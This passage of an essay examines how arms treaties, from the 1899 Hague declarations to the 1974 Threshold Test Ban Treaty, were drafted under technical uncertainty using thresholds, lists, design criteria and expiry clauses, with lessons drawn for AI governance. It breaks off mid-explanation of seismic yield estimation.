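# How Arms Agreements Were Drafted Under Technical Uncertainty, and What Carries Over to AI

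## What negotiators did not know and the drafting tools they had

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states research, build, test, deploy or use. Governments have concluded them on subjects from exploding bullets in 1868 to intercontinental missiles. In most cases, the parties are bound by a text for years or decades while engineers keep changing the technology it describes. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* found that in past attempts to restrain weapons, states often misjudged how a new technology would develop, how armies would use it and what countermeasures would appear. Some of the resulting rules were impractical, and others failed to prevent the harm that had prompted them. People now drafting limits on advanced AI, whose abilities are hard to predict and measure, face the same difficulty, and the older treaties show how several ways of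 coping with it turned out.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Negotiators may not know what a weapon can do now. Before the First World War, nobody knew how effective poison gas would be in battle, although states had already banned projectiles that spread it. They may not know what a weapon will become. The states that prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities in 1907 did not foresee how little air defences would do against bombers. They may not know what the other side is doing, as when a government has to estimate the size of a foreign underground nuclear test from seismic waves. And they may not be able to tell whether equipment with civilian uses is meant for war, since the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

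With time and testing, governments can learn what a weapon can do and what it turns into, but they need inspectors, satellites or seismometers to learn about a rival's secret programme. The purpose of a civilian item is even harder to determine, because an inspector may see every pipe in a factory and still not learn what its owner intends to do with it.

In a 2009 working paper, *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos similarly divides uncertainty into three kinds, about the state of the world, about behaviour and about preferences. The first covers a weapon's present and future abilities. The purpose of a civilian item falls partly under behaviour and partly under preferences, since it depends on what a government is doing and what it wants. One of the paper's examples, a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden to limit pollution in the Sound, the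 strait between them, shows how the kinds mix. Neither country could see with the naked eye what the other was discharging, and nobody knew how much pollution there was or how much the water could take before the damage became permanent. Some stretches of water renewed themselves poorly and needed special rules, but the drafters left it to a joint commission to identify them.

### The drafting tools

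A numerical threshold states a limit as a measured quantity, such as 150 kilotons of explosive yield for underground nuclear tests or, in several AI proposals, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The threshold is only as exact as the instruments that measure the quantity. A list names each forbidden item. Drafters often put the list in an annex, as a schedule, so that the parties can change it more easily than the treaty itself. Until they do, the list omits anything invented since it was last updated, such as a new chemical.

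A design criterion restricts a weapon according to what its makers built it to do. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre describe this focus on intended use as a way for states to avoid predicting how lasers would develop. A ban by purpose, also known as a general purpose criterion, is broader because it prohibits anything that a state intends for a hostile purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes this form, so it covers germs that nobody could have engineered at the time, but it has the drawback of making legality depend on intentions.

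Drafters sometimes leave a key term undefined. They may have no definition, or they may have two that they cannot reconcile. In the second case the ambiguity is deliberate, and each government signs with its own reading in mind. An agreed statement, by contrast, is a text recorded alongside the treaty that sets out how the parties understand one of its terms.

Specialists disagree about how much vagueness a treaty can bear. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), holds that arms control needs clear lines between the permitted and the forbidden, and that ambiguous agreements risk a slide into widespread use. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, treats vague language as a deliberate and rational choice by states that do expect the agreement to influence behaviour. When states in the Americas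 were drafting their human rights convention, they ended a long dispute over the right to life by inserting "in general" before "from the moment of conception". The two positions are partly compatible, because a vague phrase can get a text signed, as it did in the human rights talks, and still fail between enemies in wartime, which is the case CNAS mostly has in mind. Clear agreements can also be complicated. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept to very complicated missile treaties, though those had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime, not what it did in battle.

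Other tools leave the treaty's wording as it is and give the parties a way to address questions about it later. A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties settle questions of meaning and compliance. A review conference is a periodic meeting, often held every five years, at which they examine how the treaty is working and what science has changed. Many agreements provide for neither. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 by their degree of oversight: independent verification, unverified self-reporting, consultation without any binding mechanism, or no oversight. The last group was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

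A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave while the others stay. In arms treaties, it typically requires three or six months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. An escape clause, which is rarer, lets a party suspend an obligation in stated circumstances without leaving. Drafters have a legal reason to include exit terms, because a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal is presumed not to allow it under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that codifies the rules for making and interpreting treaties. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) explains that a state can overcome this presumption only by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty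 implies it.

### How a treaty comes to bind and how its words are read

A treaty usually binds in stages. Signature settles the text and, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, obliges the signing state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. In many countries it needs the legislature's approval; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. The obligations begin at entry into force, and the treaty itself normally sets the condition for this, such as an exchange of documents between two parties or a certain number of ratifications among many. The treaty with the 150-kiloton limit entered into force sixteen years after signature. In a gap that long, the knowledge behind a technical limit can change before the limit becomes law. An amendment generally has to be ratified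 too, which is a large part of why negotiators like schedules and agreed statements.

The general rule of interpretation, in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, requires readers to interpret a treaty "in good faith in accordance with the ordinary meaning" of its words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, so an agreed statement normally affects interpretation from the start. Readers must also take account of later agreements between the parties on the text's meaning, and of later practice that shows a shared understanding of it. A decision of a consultative commission, or a declaration that a review conference adopts by consensus, can therefore shape the meaning of an article without amending it. If the parties intended a special meaning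 for a term, that meaning prevails over the ordinary one.

Article 32 lets interpreters use the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty, but only as supplementary means. They may use this material to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Parties who later dispute a deliberately ambiguous term therefore tend to go back to the record of the talks, which governments often keep secret in arms negotiations.

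Neither article settles whether an old word covers a new technology. The International Court of Justice came close to an answer in 2009, in a river dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, when it held that the word "comercio" in their 1858 treaty covered boats carrying tourists. The judges reasoned that parties who put a generic term into a long-term treaty must, as a rule, have intended its meaning to evolve. On that reasoning, a drafter who writes "weapon" leaves more room to cover later technology than one who names a particular device. But few disputes about arms treaties reach a court, and the parties mostly argue such questions out between themselves.

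### What the statistics on treaty design show

Koremenos has tested whether states fit these provisions to their uncertainty, using a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, a register of more than 50,000 international agreements. The final sample has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged which problems the states had been trying to solve. A separate group answered more than 500 questions about the text of each agreement, so that nobody who had read a sunset clause could infer from it that the states had faced uncertainty. At least two people in the second group coded each agreement, and on average they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the questions. Koremenos concedes that judging the underlying problems was less straightforward, because the coders had to infer them from background research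 and each agreement's aims.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) classified 60 per cent of the sampled agreements as highly uncertain. These agreements belonged to fields in which shocks could substantially change who gained from an agreement, or in which nobody could say how it would work in practice. The 2009 working paper gave a breakdown by field, with 145 agreements coded by then.

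| Field | Agreements coded | Uncertain about the state of the world | Uncertain about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 71 | 80% | 1% |
| Environment | 25 | 48% | 28% |
| Human rights | 24 | 43% | 52% |
| Security | 25 | 68% | 8% |
| All | 145 | 66% | 15% |

Averages for security agreements, including the 8 per cent figure, are a poor guide to arms treaties alone, because the category also includes defence agreements, many of which implement an American law, the Mutual Security Act of 1951. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the 2016 book that grew out of the project, Koremenos reports that 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

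The main result comes from *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), whose formal model predicts that states will limit an agreement's duration more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when doing so is more burdensome. The sample supported this prediction. The typical agreement has a time limit, and the share with one ranges from just over half of environmental agreements to more than 80 per cent of economic ones, according to the excerpt from the book *The Continent of International Law*. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of agreements and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

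The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why an expiry date can make a commitment more credible, contrary to the usual view that states show they are serious by binding themselves. The agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Both camps could accept the quotas because they would lapse. Later agreements changed the shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. Koremenos concludes that we should judge how long the cooperation lasts rather than how long any single text does.

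The nearest parallel in arms control is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed with the states without nuclear weapons about how long the treaty should last. They were still bargaining over that clause six years into the negotiations, according to the *Conclusion* of Koremenos's 2016 book. They compromised on 25 years, after which a conference would decide on an extension. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

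Koremenos's claim that a time limit is necessary for agreement when uncertainty about the consequences is high seems too strong for arms control. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both have unlimited duration and rely on a withdrawal clause instead, though their drafters could hardly foresee how the science would develop. Koremenos's sample also contains only agreements that were concluded, so it cannot show directly how many talks failed because they lacked a time limit.

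An expiry date can also leave a gap, because the next agreement may come late or never. When the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty lapsed in 2009, American and Russian inspections stopped for more than a year, until New START entered into force. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, which Wan and colleagues count as part of the dismantling of verified arms control. Koremenos warns against treating every planned expiry as a failure. That warning is sound for the coffee agreements, which were repeatedly replaced, but it offers little reassurance when no new agreement follows.

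Figures of this kind describe what states usually do, but they don't show whether a kiloton limit will hold or a list will go out of date. The evidence for that is in particular treaties. For each treaty, the important questions are what the negotiators did not know, what wording they chose as a result, and whether, once knowledge improved, that wording still covered the right weapons and the parties could adjust it without starting again.

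## Bans agreed before a weapon was in wide use, 1899 to 1995

Tsar Nicholas II called the 1899 peace conference at The Hague in the hope of limiting armaments. The delegates refused every limit on the guns, powders and explosives that their armies relied on, but they accepted bans on gas shells and on bombs dropped from balloons, both of which hardly existed yet.

### Bombs from balloons

An army that wanted to bomb from the air in 1899 had to use a free balloon, which drifted with the wind. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a legal history of attempts to restrict air warfare, found very few records of anyone trying. Austrian forces attacking Venice in 1849 sent up small balloons carrying bombs, and by most accounts the wind changed and blew them back over the Austrian lines. Steerable aircraft were still experimental. A French electric airship had flown in 1884, Count Zeppelin was building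 his first airship, and the United States government had given the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 towards an aeroplane that could carry a man.

Russia proposed a permanent ban on bombing from balloons, and a sub-commission agreed. In the full commission, Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, moved to limit the ban to five years, objecting that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". He argued that a drifting balloon would drop its bombs on people who had no part in the battle, with no benefit to the side using it, but that a steerable machine might concentrate destruction at the points that mattered, as good artillery did. The Russian delegate held out for ten years, then accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

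Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, wrote in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that the delegates had acted "for humanitarian reasons alone", though he went on to say that the time limit preserved their liberty of action if inventors made progress. Royse sees no humanitarian motive, only governments giving up a useless device for as long as it was likely to stay useless. The two accounts are closer than they look, because a weapon that nobody can aim is both cruel and ineffective, and the delegates could condemn it without deciding which they objected to. A steerable aircraft would force them to decide, and the five-year limit postponed that decision.

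Declaration (IV,1) covered anything thrown or dropped from balloons, and also "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include aeroplanes. The German delegate had asked for the word "new" so that the phrase would cover only methods not yet invented, not weapons already in service.

lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, gives the expiry date as 4 September 1905. Nobody had bombed from the air in the meantime. The declaration bound both Russia and Japan when they went to war in 1904, and both used only tethered balloons, for observation. Royse doubts that the law had anything to do with it, since a crew that drifted over enemy lines in a free balloon faced almost certain capture.

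By the time the Second Hague Conference met in June 1907, governments had begun to learn what airships could do. A French airship, the Lebaudy, had covered 60 miles in a single flight at nearly 25 miles an hour, and the French had carried out bombing trials from airships. In Royse's account, governments now voted largely according to their strength in the air. Most small states wanted to renew the ban, and so did Britain, whose navy could not stop an airship. France, the leading air power, opposed it. Germany said it would agree only if all the great powers did, which the jurist Christian Meurer called a polite refusal.

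The new declaration kept the old wording but set the ban to last until the close of a Third Peace Conference. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration*, 27 of the 44 states adopted it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Opponents of a special rule for aircraft preferred to add "by any means whatsoever" to the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns. Because that rule depended on the target, drafters did not have to predict how the technology would develop, but armies had to agree on what "undefended" meant.

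The first test came in Libya in November 1911, when the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped bombs on Ottoman positions from an aeroplane. The Ottoman government protested, and Italy replied that the declaration mentioned only balloons, according to Afterburner's *112 years since the first bomb dropping from an aircraft*. This was a poor reading of the text because it ignored the phrase "new methods". Italy had a much better defence, which was that it had never signed the 1907 declaration. *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a contemporary note in the American Journal of International Law, explained that the declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another.

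The bombing achieved little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Airpower Turns 100* counts 712 Italian sorties and a few hundred bombs, and cites a British War Office estimate of 26 Turkish dead from bombing between March and June 1912. So when the great powers refused in 1907 to give up a weapon that was still feeble four years later, they were protecting what they expected it to become.

The First World War began before the third conference could meet, and the conference was never held. The 1907 declaration therefore remains formally in force among the states that ratified it, although it has restrained nobody. The original ban held for its five years because no army could use what it forbade. Its drafters had worded it broadly enough to cover aeroplanes, but this made no difference because the states building aircraft declined to renew it on any wording. The five-year limit did work as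 Crozier intended, since it made governments decide again once they knew more. But by then the states whose consent mattered most were also the ones best placed to use the weapon.

### Gas shells, gas cylinders and the Geneva Protocol

The parties to Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The ban had no expiry date, and the main European powers had joined it by 1907, so it was in force when the First World War began.

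Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote against the ban on gas shells. He argued that nobody had yet built or tested such a shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive, or whether it would be more or less merciful than the weapons they allowed. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and that it was illogical to worry about choking men with gas while accepting torpedoes that left hundreds of sailors to drown. Mahan and Crozier both complained that the conference was legislating in ignorance, but Crozier favored a ban that would expire, while Mahan wanted no ban until the facts were known.

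On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders and let the wind carry about 170 metric tons of chlorine over the opposing trenches (figures from Dave Roos, writing for the History channel's website). Cylinders are not projectiles, so the attack fell outside the declaration's literal text. The words "sole object" left a second gap. In October 1914, German guns had fired shrapnel shells that also contained an irritant powder, so spreading the irritant was not the shells' only object. Even governments were unclear about how much the word "sole" mattered. Britain's note of accession, printed in the UK Treaty Series (1907), omitted the word when quoting the ban in English, although the French text, the only authentic one, contained its equivalent.

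The gaps in the declaration's wording matter less than they first appear to. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the declaration as applying older customary rules against poison to one instrument. The Hague regulations on land warfare, which also bound Germany, forbade poison in any form, and a lawyer could have condemned the cylinders on that ground alone. By 1916 French and German artillery were both firing shells filled with gas and little else, which plainly breached the declaration even on its narrowest reading. The loose wording gave Germany an argument for its first attack, but the ban collapsed because each side believed that gas might break the deadlock in the trenches and feared that the other would use it first.

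Experience did not settle Mahan's question about mercy either. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, from a website on chemical disarmament, says defenders of gas cited casualty figures after the war. Britain officially listed 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062 (3.3 per cent) died, and such figures made gas look humane compared with shellfire. Documents declassified later showed that the official statistics left out whole categories of victims.

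In 1922 the victors tried again at a naval conference in Washington. A subcommittee of experts reported that no agreement could restrict research into new gases, that industry used several of the known ones, and that the differences between gases gave no basis for limiting them. It advised banning the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, rejected this advice and proposed a resolution that covered all gases, whatever their chemistry. It took its language from the peace treaty with Germany and condemned warfare with "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". France objected to the treaty's rules on submarines, so neither the treaty nor the resolution in it entered into force.

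At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925, the United States proposed to ban the export of gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". According to slides published by The Trench (2018), the proposal failed because several of the gases had large legitimate markets and the delegates could not find a way to tell a military shipment from a commercial one. They instead adopted a short protocol banning the use of such gases, based on the Washington text, and extended the ban to bacteriological warfare.

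The Geneva Protocol closed both gaps in the 1899 declaration. It covers gas from a shell, a cylinder or a spray tank, whatever else the device does. It also covered substances that nobody had yet discovered. A German chemist found the first nerve agent in 1936, and no government could plausibly argue that it was not a poisonous gas. The text was less clear about tear gas. The English version refers to "other gases" and the equally authentic French version to similar ones ("similaires"), so states disagreed for decades about whether tear gas was banned. In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that it was. The United States, which was using tear gas in Vietnam and had not yet ratified the protocol, voted against.

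The protocol's record is mixed. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although all four states were parties to the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. The main armies in Europe fought the Second World War without gas, even though Germany had made thousands of tons of nerve agent.

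The same words applied in every case, so better drafting cannot explain that pattern. Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas, and neither could Iran for most of its war. Germany and Britain could each expect retaliation, and many governments had joined the protocol with reservations that let them use gas if an enemy did so first. CNAS likewise attributes wartime restraint in general to fear of reprisal, not to international disapproval. It also credits the simplicity of the rule "no gas", which gives both sides a line they can recognise. The wording probably helped because states that already had reason to hold back did not have to argue about which gas, or how much, broke the rule. The protocol left them free to make and store the weapons, a gap that the Chemical Weapons Convention closed in 1993.

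### Weather and earthquakes as weapons

From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over the supply roads from North Vietnam to the south, to prolong the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. They flew about 2,600 missions, and nobody could establish how much extra rain fell. After the press exposed the operation, the Senate called for a ban on such methods. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties in 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977.

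The negotiators wanted to ban mostly speculative techniques, such as deliberately triggering earthquakes, tidal waves and cyclones, which no state knew how to do. They therefore defined the banned techniques by their mechanism, as any technique for changing the dynamics, composition or structure of the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The parties promise not to make hostile use of such techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to destroy, damage or injure another party. Because of the "or", an attack that meets any one of the three conditions is unlawful.

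None of those adjectives has an obvious size. The negotiating committee in Geneva attached agreed understandings, which it sent to the General Assembly along with the text:

| Term | Meaning under the understanding |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or approximately a season |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

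Only the first two definitions include anything like a number, and both numbers are orders of magnitude. The committee had good reason to confine these definitions to this convention, since another treaty of 1977 uses similar terms differently. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. Because it uses "and" rather than "or", all three conditions must be met, and its negotiators generally took "long-term" to mean decades.

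Mexico led the opposition to the threshold. Its diplomats argued that a treaty forbidding only large effects implies that states may use the same techniques on a smaller scale, and that states would learn to produce large effects through small uses. The United States answered that minor cases would be hard to detect and to tell apart from ordinary weather, and would fill the complaints procedure with disputes nobody could resolve. The General Assembly approved the text by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Turkey signed but declared that the three terms still needed clearer definition and that it would interpret them for itself until then.

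Strictly, a treaty that is silent about small uses does not authorise them, and other rules of war still apply. The committee also narrowed the gap with another understanding, which lists examples such as earthquakes, changes in weather patterns and damage to the ozone layer, and presumes that causing any of them as a weapon will produce effects above the threshold. Mexico still had a point, because the treaty might not forbid the rainmaking that prompted it, the only known case of rainmaking in war. Cloud seeding over a long stretch of road could well affect several hundred square kilometres, but the rain must also be the means of destruction, damage or injury, and it is doubtful that a muddy road qualifies.

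No party has accused another of a breach under the convention's complaints procedure. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and the smoke lasted for months. But Iraq had signed the convention without ratifying it, and many lawyers doubted that burning oil amounts to manipulating a natural process. Apart from that dispute, the ban has faced no serious test, and weak demand is enough to explain why. Cloud seeding has small and uncertain effects, and armies still cannot steer storms. No one has had to apply the understandings' thresholds, several hundred square kilometres for area and a season for duration, to an actual case.

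### Lasers that blind

Blinding laser weapons were close to entering service when states banned them. By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these beams could burn the retina of anyone who looked into them. A weapon designed to blind would need little more power. The United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser to use against enemy sensors, and a Chinese company was offering a laser called the ZM-87 for export, with eye injury among its advertised effects. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and in October 1995 states adopted one in Vienna as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which they can add rules on particular arms.

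The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons applies to lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only purpose in combat or just one of several. It protects only unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A limit on power or wavelength would also have covered laser rangefinders, and no army would have accepted that. The words "or as one of their combat functions" prevent a maker from escaping the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. The 1899 declaration on gas projectiles had left that gap, which gunners could use by firing a shell that carried both shrapnel and irritant.

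Delegates at The Hague had disagreed about design too. The 1899 conference also banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, such as those whose hard jacket does not fully cover the core. Crozier warned of the danger "in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details". An engineer who wanted a crueller wound could keep the full jacket but make part of it too thin to matter, or build a bullet that turned end over end on impact. Crozier proposed forbidding any bullet that did more than put a man out of action, but other delegates found this too vague. The laser protocol falls between these positions. It specifies no component that an engineer could design around, but whether it bans a weapon depends on what the makers were trying to achieve.

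Evidence that a laser was designed to blind can be hard to get, though the hardware offers some. Visible and near-infrared light passes through the eye and focuses on the retina, whereas the front of the eye absorbs longer infrared wavelengths. An engineer who wants a harmless rangefinder can choose those longer wavelengths, so an anti-personnel laser in the visible range raises the suspicion that it was meant to blind. Sales brochures and test reports can also provide evidence if inspectors or journalists find them, but the protocol itself provides for no inspections.

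The drafters defined the injury using a clinical measure. Permanent blindness means an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, and serious disability is equivalent to an acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 200. Any eye doctor can apply the test, so this part of the treaty leaves little room for dispute, unlike "severe" in the environmental convention. The standard is also demanding, since a soldier who loses one eye completely and keeps good sight in the other is not blind under the protocol.

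The ban expressly excludes blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. It also permits dazzlers, which are meant to overwhelm a person's sight only temporarily. American troops later used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance, since a beam that is safe at 300 metres may injure at 20. The parties must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser. This duty, rather than the ban, covers a soldier who turns a rangefinder on someone's eyes, because the device was not designed to blind. The Red Cross had wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, which would have prohibited the soldier's act as well as weapons designed to blind.

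The ban has held better than the other three. The United States cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in the weeks around the Vienna conference, production of the ZM-87 ended within a few years, and no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers as a standard weapon since. In one incident in 2018, the United States complained that lasers near a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its aircrew. China denied the allegation.

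CNAS says that the ban on blinding lasers has worked "remarkably well to date" and gives much of the credit to a clear and simple line. That seems only partly right, because the rule is simple to state but its text contains a design test, a medical threshold and a broad exception. Weak demand probably contributed more to the ban's success. A soldier who can hold a beam on an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, so armies lost little by agreeing. They did value laser rangefinders, target designators and lasers that disable sensors. The drafting was important here because the "specifically designed" test let governments give up blinding weapons and keep these other lasers.

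Armies are now fielding far more powerful lasers to shoot down drones. These can blind people at a considerable distance, but they are designed to burn through airframes, so the protocol treats any such injuries as incidental.

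## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 3 July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit was a number, whereas the bans described so far depended on what kind of weapon a state used or what its makers had designed it to do. Both countries had given up tests in the air, in space and under water in 1963, so the limit applied to the only kind of test they still conducted.

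A kiloton originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Because measurements of TNT's energy vary, American scientists redefined the kiloton as 10¹² calories, and Soviet scientists used the same figure. This made the unit almost exact, but the yield of a test was still hard to measure precisely. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that in 1974 American seismologists working from stations outside the Soviet Union could estimate the yield of a Soviet test only to within a factor of about two.

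### How the treaty got its number

Because they could not reach an agreement on missiles, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted something else to sign at their Moscow summit. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev took part in the talks and describes them in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). The delegations drafted the text in about three weeks and printed it on treaty paper with a blank for the yield limit.

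Weapons officials in both countries had wanted more elaborate restrictions than a single yield limit. The Soviet ministries proposed a sliding scale, with one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) called for a threshold at seismic magnitude 5.8 and an annual quota of five tests. Timerbaev's delegation dropped the Soviet scale because the Americans would not discuss figures and because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. At the summit, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that the American side had proposed 150 kilotons "and only a single threshold", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

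The drafters also had to choose a unit. Two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, described a limit on seismic magnitude as the standard form of a threshold ban. Magnitude is what a distant seismometer records, so each party could have checked compliance directly from its own instruments. But the same magnitude can come from very different bombs. By the advisers' figures, a magnitude of 4.5 meant about 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock, and a tester could shrink the signal further by firing the bomb in an underground cavity, a trick known as decoupling. A limit in kilotons applies to the quantity that weapon designers care about, but the other side has to infer it. (The AI proposals that cap training computation do the reverse and limit what is easier to count.)

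There are two accounts of how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Kissinger learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing below 150, and raised the offer. According to Timerbaev's diary, Kissinger's former deputy William Hyland told him at an embassy reception in 1984 that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had settled on 200, and that Nixon then insisted on 150. This account is second-hand and was given ten years after the event, though Timerbaev thought it fairly reliable. In both accounts, the bargaining was about how large a test the weapons programmes needed.

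Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so measurement accuracy could not have decided between them. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 was chosen because it did little to restrict the American programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing large weapons. Large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, where it was thought to have tested up to about three megatons underground. The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the threshold, including designs for the MX and Trident II missiles, and assumed that the Soviets were doing the same. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had told Kissinger in advance that a threshold ban would be "essentially a cosmetic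 agreement".

### Unintended breaches, test-site data and peaceful explosions

A state that tests close to a limit may exceed it by accident, because designers cannot predict a new bomb's yield exactly. The American Bravo test of 1954 produced 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected. The two governments therefore recorded an understanding, which went to the Senate with the treaty in 1976. In it they acknowledged the uncertainty in predicting yields and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

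Van der Vink and Paine report that people called this understanding the "whoops" clause. It left "slight" undefined and covered only one of the two relevant uncertainties. It excused a test that exceeded 150 kilotons because the designers misjudged the yield, but it did not address a test that stayed within the limit and looked too large on a foreign seismometer. Nearly all the later trouble came from such readings.

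The drafters planned to correct inaccurate yield estimates through calibration. A protocol confined tests to declared sites and required each side to share the sites' coordinates and geology. For each geologically distinct area, each side also had to give the yields of two past explosions, as near to 150 kilotons as possible and never below 15. The other side could then use these known yields to correct its formula for that site. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification. Senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, and without approval the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit anyway, but the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

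Peaceful nuclear explosions needed a separate agreement. The Soviet Union was using them to make gas storage caverns and put out burning wells, and wanted to continue, while the United States had carried out its last one in 1973. A nuclear device for digging a canal is not essentially different from a weapon, so an exemption for peaceful uses would have let either country test weapons above the limit by calling the tests engineering. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 28 May 1976 therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each individual explosion. A group of explosions fired together could total 1,500 kilotons if the other side could confirm that no single one exceeded 150.

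These explosions took place in scattered locations whose geology foreign seismologists had not studied. The Soviet Union therefore agreed for the first time to allow foreign observers on its territory at any event planned to exceed 150 kilotons in total. The observers could take measurements but had no access to the device. A Joint Consultative Commission would handle practical questions. Agreeing on these terms took a year and a half, compared with about three weeks for the weapons treaty.

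### From a seismogram to a yield

Estimating a yield begins with a magnitude. American analysts in 1974 used only P waves, the compressions that travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. At each station the analyst measures the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, *a*, in nanometres, and the time in seconds that one cycle takes, *T*. The magnitude is then

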